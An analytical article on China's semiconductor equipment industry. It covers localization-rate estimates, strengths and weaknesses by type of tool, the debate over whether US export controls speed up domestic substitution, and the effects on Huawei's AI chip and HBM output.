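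Profits are an even worse guide. Piotech's net profit more than quadrupled in the nine months, and AMEC's more than tripled, largely because their investments, mostly in other companies, rose in value. AMEC made 953 million yuan by selling some of its shares in Piotech. Excluding one-off items, AMEC's profit rose by 83%.

All these companies also book revenue long after they win an order. Piotech usually takes 3 to 6 months to deliver a machine, and customers in the industry then test machines for 3 to 24 months. Some of the revenue in the table therefore comes from orders that fabs placed before the listing. AMEC has more than 18 billion yuan in unfilled orders, and its delivery slots for etching and deposition tools are full into the first half of 2027.

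### How much of its equipment does China make?

The localization rate is the share of chipmaking equipment bought or used in China that Chinese firms supply, and estimates of it differ widely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts it at 9.6% for 2023, while the investment research firm Bernstein puts it at 15% for the same year. The China Semiconductor Industry Association reports a rise from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The French market researcher Yole has the longest series of estimates.

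| Source | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | – | 9.6% (2023) |
| Bernstein | – | 15% (2023) |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) |
| Yole | 8% (2021) | 23.2% (2025) |

These figures do not form a single series because their definitions differ. Read from top to bottom, the table appears to show the rate more than tripling in two years. Yole's numbers, which at least come from one source, show it nearly tripling in four years.

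The definition can change the rate a great deal. If a fab buys nine Chinese machines at $2 million each and one ASML machine at $60 million, 90% of its new machines are Chinese, but only 23% of its spending goes to Chinese firms. The rate also depends on whether the estimate includes testing and packaging equipment, and whether it includes the plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, which have less reason to buy Chinese machines. Estimates of installed machines will lag behind estimates of new purchases. The rate also depends on which machines count as Chinese. ACM Shanghai builds its machines in China but belongs mostly to an American company, and a machine counted as fully Chinese may contain a Korean robot arm and Japanese pumps.

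The toolmakers' accounts provide a rough check on the domestic share of equipment spending. NAURA, AMEC and ACM Shanghai together had revenue of 47.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, or about $9 billion annualized. That is 18% of the $49.3 billion that SEMI says China spent in 2025. The three companies' true share is probably lower, because some of NAURA's revenue comes from products other than chipmaking tools and Chinese spending may have risen in 2026. But this total omits many smaller toolmakers, so an overall domestic share of 20% or more is now plausible. Whether it is nearer to 20% or 35% cannot be determined from these accounts.

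### From cleaning to lithography

China's toolmakers are strongest in cleaning, etching and deposition. ACM had nearly 9% of the world cleaning market in 2025, which implies a market of about $7 billion. If Chinese fabs bought a third of the world's cleaning tools, ACM supplied about a quarter of what they bought, and NAURA and smaller firms supplied some of the rest. In etching and deposition, Chinese press reports from early 2026 put the domestic share above 40%.

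Chinese toolmakers are much further behind in inspection equipment, which detects defects and measures whether each layer matches the design. The American company KLA dominates the market, and by most estimates Chinese firms hold less than a tenth of it in China. Skyverse, a leading Chinese supplier, lost 95 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, although it made a profit in the third quarter and its sales are growing.

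In lithography, the domestic share is close to zero. Fabs making advanced chips in China rely on ASML's immersion machines, which use deep-ultraviolet light and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. Further reports of a Chinese immersion machine followed in July 2026. To compete with ASML's machines, a Chinese machine must not only print a pattern but also align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, and keep doing so while processing well over a hundred wafers an hour.

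Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which only ASML sells, uses light of a much shorter wavelength and is harder still. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Either way, Chinese fabs will depend on older lithography for the AI processors they make in the next year or more.

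### Selling abroad

ACM is trying to depend less on Chinese customers. In early 2026 it delivered several cleaning machines to a foundry in Singapore, its first at a fab there, and won packaging orders from a technology company in North America and a packaging firm in Singapore. Hsiao (2026) reports in *ACM Research's Shanghai unit leans on overseas installs, panel-level plating* that ACM Shanghai is counting on installations outside mainland China, and on equipment for panel-level packaging, for its next stage of growth. The business is still overwhelmingly Chinese. At the end of March 2026, $330 million of the group's $348 million in plant, equipment and leased property was in mainland China, and less than $10 million was in the United States.

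ACM Research is expanding in the United States. In early November 2026 it was about to open an operations centre in Oregon, according to International Business Times. Intel's main research fabs are also in Oregon. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Intel had tested two of ACM's wet-etching tools for possible use in 14A, its most advanced manufacturing process. Reuters found no evidence that Intel had broken any rule, and Intel said it did not use ACM's tools in production. ACM would not discuss particular customers but confirmed it had sold several machines from its Asian factories to US customers.

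Critics in Washington objected that Intel's know-how could leak to China through ACM, that cheaper machines from a company with Chinese roots could push out Western toolmakers, and that Beijing might use the machines for sabotage. The Entity List does little about competition or sabotage, since it restricts what ACM Shanghai may receive, not what it may sell. It does bear on leaks. If ACM's engineers in Oregon learn something unpublished from an American customer that would improve a machine, they need a licence to share it with colleagues in Shanghai.

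## Do export controls speed up China's move to its own equipment?

Critics of export controls often say the controls backfire by pushing China to build its own chipmaking machines. This criticism combines three claims: that controls make China's government and fabs more eager for domestic equipment, that controls make this equipment improve faster than it otherwise would, and that controls therefore fail to limit China's AI computing power. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next. A fab may want Chinese machines that do not yet work well, and those machines may improve quickly but still be worse than the foreign ones they replace.

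### Fabs with no alternative

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) that export controls made Chinese fabs themselves want domestic equipment, because they feared being cut off from foreign suppliers. Before the controls tightened, they write, Chinese machines had only 10 to 15% of the home market, despite state support since 2014, because few fabs wanted them.

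Paul Triolo explains in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) how such purchases lead to better machines. A toolmaker learns a great deal from seeing its machine run in a working fab, but a fab that can buy from Lam Research has little reason to risk its yield on a Chinese machine. Once the fab can't buy the better machine, it must use an imperfect Chinese one or go without, so it has a reason to help the supplier fix the faults. Triolo reports that NAURA and AMEC have replaced American suppliers at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC and moved from copying foreign designs to refining their own.

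A former NAURA employee quoted in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) said that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance until the US restrictions of 2023. By late 2025, NAURA had etching tools working in a 14-nanometre process and was testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. It had also developed electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, to replace worn parts in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service.

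This is good evidence that fabs became more willing to try Chinese machines, and fair evidence that the machines improved as a result. But much of it comes from anonymous industry sources, who cannot know how far NAURA would have got without the controls.

### The unpublished 50% requirement

The Chinese government has also been pushing fabs towards domestic machines. Three people told Reuters that chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese-made. Officials usually reject applications that fall short. They would prefer a much higher share, and one source said they eventually want plants to use only domestic equipment. China has not published the rule, and its industry ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions. Triolo thinks the guidance may not be written down.

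The requirement makes it harder to tell how much the US controls have done, because it leads fabs to choose Chinese suppliers even where American, Japanese or Korean machines remain available. Some of the recent growth in Chinese suppliers' sales would probably stop if Beijing dropped the requirement, regardless of US policy. But Beijing might never have imposed it without the controls. Officials relax the requirement for advanced production lines because there are not enough suitable Chinese machines, so it is weakest in the fabs that matter most for AI.

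The Chinese government publicly objects to the controls, which its commerce ministry has said disrupt the global supply chain. President Xi Jinping has also called for a "whole nation" effort to make the chip supply chain self-sufficient. These positions are consistent, since the government may resent the harm the controls do and still use them to persuade fabs to support a policy it already had.

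### Ambitions older than the controls

Gregory Allen set out the case against the acceleration claim in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024). China called for self-sufficiency in chip technology as early as 2006. In 2015, three years before the US action against the telecoms company ZTE that opened the current era of controls, a Chinese government roadmap set targets for equipment:

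| Target | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms supply 50% of equipment for 90–32 nm processes | 2020 |
| Chinese firms supply 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm processes | 2025 |
| China makes its own immersion lithography machines | 2025 |
| China makes its own EUV lithography machines | 2030 |

In Allen's data, research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China rose to the top in solar cells and electric vehicles without US export controls to spur it on. Foreign companies that stay in China can also train their future rivals. Tesla's Shanghai factory now buys more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped develop also serve its Chinese competitors.

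Triolo rejects the idea that China would have done all this anyway. He thinks chips differ from other industries because fabs could not compete at the cutting edge with inferior tools and would have kept avoiding them. He and Allen disagree partly because Allen cites documents showing what the government wanted, while Triolo is writing about fabs, which had ignored the government's wishes for years.

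YMTC's history supports both men. In 2019 the memory maker began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 full-time staff at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to the company at the time, so Allen can say that the campaign came before them. But YMTC acted because it had seen what happened to ZTE and feared it would be next. If fear was enough to start the campaign, lifting the controls now would probably not end it, because Washington could bring them back. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC still depends on foreign equipment for advanced NAND, while Triolo reports that it already has a fully domestic line for such chips. Both accounts could be right if that line is small.

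Allen accepts that controls increased China's desire for its own equipment. But he argues that progress also takes ability, meaning engineers, parts, know-how and customers, and that by 2022 Chinese toolmakers already had nearly all the money and enthusiasm they could use. Reuters' figures on lithography show the gap between desire and ability. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about $285,000, while ASML's machines sell for tens of millions of dollars, so most of the orders must have been for parts or simple equipment. The secretary-general of the toolmakers' trade association describes a similar problem in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026), saying that dozens of firms now make much the same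 products.

### Does Allen's argument survive 2025?

Allen's market data ended in 2023. The Chinese industry association reports that Chinese tools' share rose from 25% to 35% in 2025, which looks like a change from the earlier trend. Shivakumar and colleagues note that 35% exceeds the 30% target for 2025, but that target was for equipment used in 20- to 14-nanometre processes. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives the 35% as a share of all tools installed. Shivakumar and colleagues think the gains came mostly from older processes.

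Stockpiling could also distort the trend. Chinese fabs bought foreign machines early in case the next round of controls blocked the purchases. Suppose Chinese toolmakers sell $8 billion of machines a year while fabs import $32 billion, for a domestic share of 20%. If the fabs then stop stockpiling and import only $24 billion, the share rises to 25% even though Chinese toolmakers' sales haven't grown.

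This does not seem to be the main explanation for 2025, because Gartner's estimate of total Chinese spending hardly changed that year. If the association's shares measure spending, Chinese toolmakers' sales must therefore have risen by nearly 40%. That is roughly in line with the first half of 2025, when revenue rose by 30% at NAURA and 44% at AMEC, although ACM's grew by only 15% over the whole year.

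Allen's description of Chinese toolmakers as small suppliers confined to old processes is therefore out of date. His distinction between the desire to switch to Chinese equipment and the ability to do so still holds. The 2025 figures do not show that controls caused the growth, since subsidies, the 50% requirement and a boom in memory chips also contributed to it.

### Foreign machines kept arriving

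Some supporters of controls reply that the policy has hardly been tried. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates US competition with the Chinese Communist Party, reported in October 2025 that the world's five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024. This was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of their revenue. China's share of the immersion lithography machines ASML sold rose from 26% to 70% over the same two years.

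The committee found large gaps in the controls. The three American toolmakers cut their sales to companies already under US restrictions by 56%, but sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to such companies more than tripled. BIS also approved many exports. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS refused 22 and granted 110, probably mostly for older processes.

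These figures come from the companies' own data, and they weaken both sides' conclusions. They do not show that strict controls would fail. But if most Chinese fabs could still get most foreign machines, outright denial of those machines cannot explain most of the Chinese toolmakers' growth either. Fear of future controls and Beijing's procurement rule probably explain more of it.

Equipment makers also object that sales to China fund the research that keeps them ahead. Allen answers with a thought experiment about selling nuclear submarines to China. The sales would bring American shipyards revenue and might make Chinese shipyards seem less necessary, but China would take the submarines apart and keep funding its own shipyards. The example shows that revenue does not always outweigh what a buyer learns, but it does not establish whether it does for etching machines.

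The toolmakers' executives have also played down the loss. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China could not build fabs, other countries would build them instead. That is plausible for fabs making chips the world market needs anyway, but less so for those China builds mainly to avoid relying on foreign suppliers, because no other country would build them.

### Comparing types of machine

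If controls were the main cause of progress, Chinese firms should be furthest ahead in the machines that foreigners refuse to sell them. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that Chinese firms gained market share in 2025 in ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning equipment, but lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment. For lithography, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares a planned Chinese output of five machines a year with ASML's 130.

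| Equipment | Access to foreign machines | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | None | A prototype that has made no chips |
| Immersion lithography | Newest models barred, older ones widely sold | Very small output |
| Etching and deposition | US machines barred from advanced fabs, many others available | About 40% of the home market |
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | Some types restricted, many Japanese machines available | About 50% of the home market |
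| Assembly, test and packaging | Many types unrestricted | Lost market share in 2025 |
| Solar-cell equipment | Unrestricted | Dominates world production |

The differences in this table are explained more by how hard each machine is to build than by export controls. China has made the least progress in EUV lithography, which has been under the tightest restrictions for the longest time, but it took over the market for solar-cell equipment, which had no restrictions.

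The best evidence that export controls speed up the move comes from packaging. The research group Epoch AI notes that the controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding chips together, and that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of them, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies bought more of the best foreign machines where they still could, which fits the argument that fabs turn to domestic tools when they have to. However, one year of data during an AI boom is limited evidence.

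ACM's history fits poorly with the claim that export controls speed up China's move to its own equipment. ACM first proved its cleaning technology at SK Hynix, a Korean company that could buy from anyone, and ACM Shanghai already had more than a fifth of the Chinese market for cleaning equipment in 2020.

### Machines and their parts

Controls that stop Chinese fabs from buying foreign machines create demand for Chinese ones, but controls on parts make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to meet that demand. Allen suggests that this difference may explain why research spending grew more slowly after 2021. The early controls alarmed China but still let its toolmakers buy American components and advice, while the October 2022 controls restricted both. He adds that the data cannot rule out stockpiling as the cause, since fabs that had stockpiled foreign machines had less need for Chinese ones.

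The House Select Committee on the CCP similarly argues that if foreigners withhold only a few types of machine, Chinese firms can replace those one at a time, learning in busy fabs that otherwise run on foreign equipment. The committee wants to ban far more types at once, so that China would have to replace them all while its fabs struggled to expand. It also wants tighter controls on components, because toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from outside suppliers. It also proposes applying the foreign direct product rule to every Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List. That would cover ACM Shanghai, whose listing lacks a Footnote 5 designation.

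A wider ban would work only if Japan and the Netherlands joined in or gave way. Otherwise Chinese fabs would buy from Tokyo Electron instead of Lam, and American companies would bear the cost. Allen warns that half measures "incur nearly all of the costs of an aggressive export control policy" and bring few of the benefits.

US controls affect both demand for ACM's machines and its supply of parts. For example, ACM makes machines that fill a chip's vertical connections with copper, a step in chip stacking. Epoch AI lists this step as one for which the US restricts foreign equipment, and names Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron as the main suppliers. Memory makers that cannot buy from them have a reason to try ACM, but the Entity List makes it harder for ACM to get parts. ACM's record order book suggests that the boost to demand is currently the larger effect, though its thinner margins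 are consistent with difficulty getting parts.

The argument that export controls speed up China's move to its own equipment also applies to controls on parts. A toolmaker that cannot buy American valves buys them from a Chinese supplier, just as a fab that cannot buy tools from Lam buys them from NAURA. The listing may therefore slow ACM for a few years and leave it buying more of its parts from Chinese suppliers afterwards.

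Measuring the net effect of export controls on ACM would require knowing what the company would have sold if Washington had restricted its foreign competitors but not its suppliers, and if Washington had restricted neither. Nobody can observe this, or how China's wider industry would have developed with the same subsidies, ambitions and AI boom but no controls. Comparisons between companies and types of machine are therefore the best evidence available.

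### From tools to AI chips

Controls could speed up Chinese toolmaking and still limit China's computing power. Without them, SMIC could have bought EUV machines and Huawei could have gone on ordering chips from TSMC. China remains worse off until its own equipment makes up for both losses. Triolo thinks the strategy of targeting chokepoints has already failed. Shivakumar and colleagues accept that controls have kept China from making chips much beyond the 7-nanometre generation, but doubt that the advantage will last.

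Estimates of Chinese output vary a lot. For 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government assessment that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 Ascend processors domestically, and another estimate of 800,000. Part of the difference may lie in what counts as domestic, because many of that year's chips contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and a processor may contain several.)

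Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's own output for the year comes to about 23 million H100s on the same measure, so Huawei's is less than 4% of it. Most of Huawei's processors either do without HBM or use foreign supplies of it:

| Memory | Ascend processors in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory instead of HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
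| Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It expects the stockpile to run out this year, and estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Other Chinese designers add to the total. Cambricon was aiming for about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. But TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that the company would have to compete for capacity on one of SMIC's most advanced processes. It is also uncertain how many chips that capacity yields. Triolo repeats a calculation that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would yield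 three million dies, but elsewhere reports that SMIC gets fewer than ten good Ascend dies from a wafer. At six per wafer, the same wafers would yield 600,000 dies, enough for 300,000 of Huawei's two-die processors.

CXMT is the main Chinese source of HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that it devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. They estimate that 35% of the memory dies for its HBM3 work and that 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%, which they blame on both equipment limits and inexperience. CXMT also has a financial reason to favor ordinary DRAM, which currently earns it more than HBM and gives over three times as much memory per wafer. Better machines alone would not change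 that, though the government could press the company to make more HBM anyway.

Lithography limits what each processor can do. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay with 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes until at least 2030, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that a Shanghai company has begun producing immersion lithography machines. These could eventually help SMIC make more chips of this class, but probably not more advanced ones, because SMIC already uses immersion machines.

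Epoch AI's model separates the effects of memory and chip design. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory, which together give it nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much computing power. Better Chinese tools for etching, deposition, cleaning and plating can help close the memory gap, but they do much less to increase transistor density, for which China needs better lithography.
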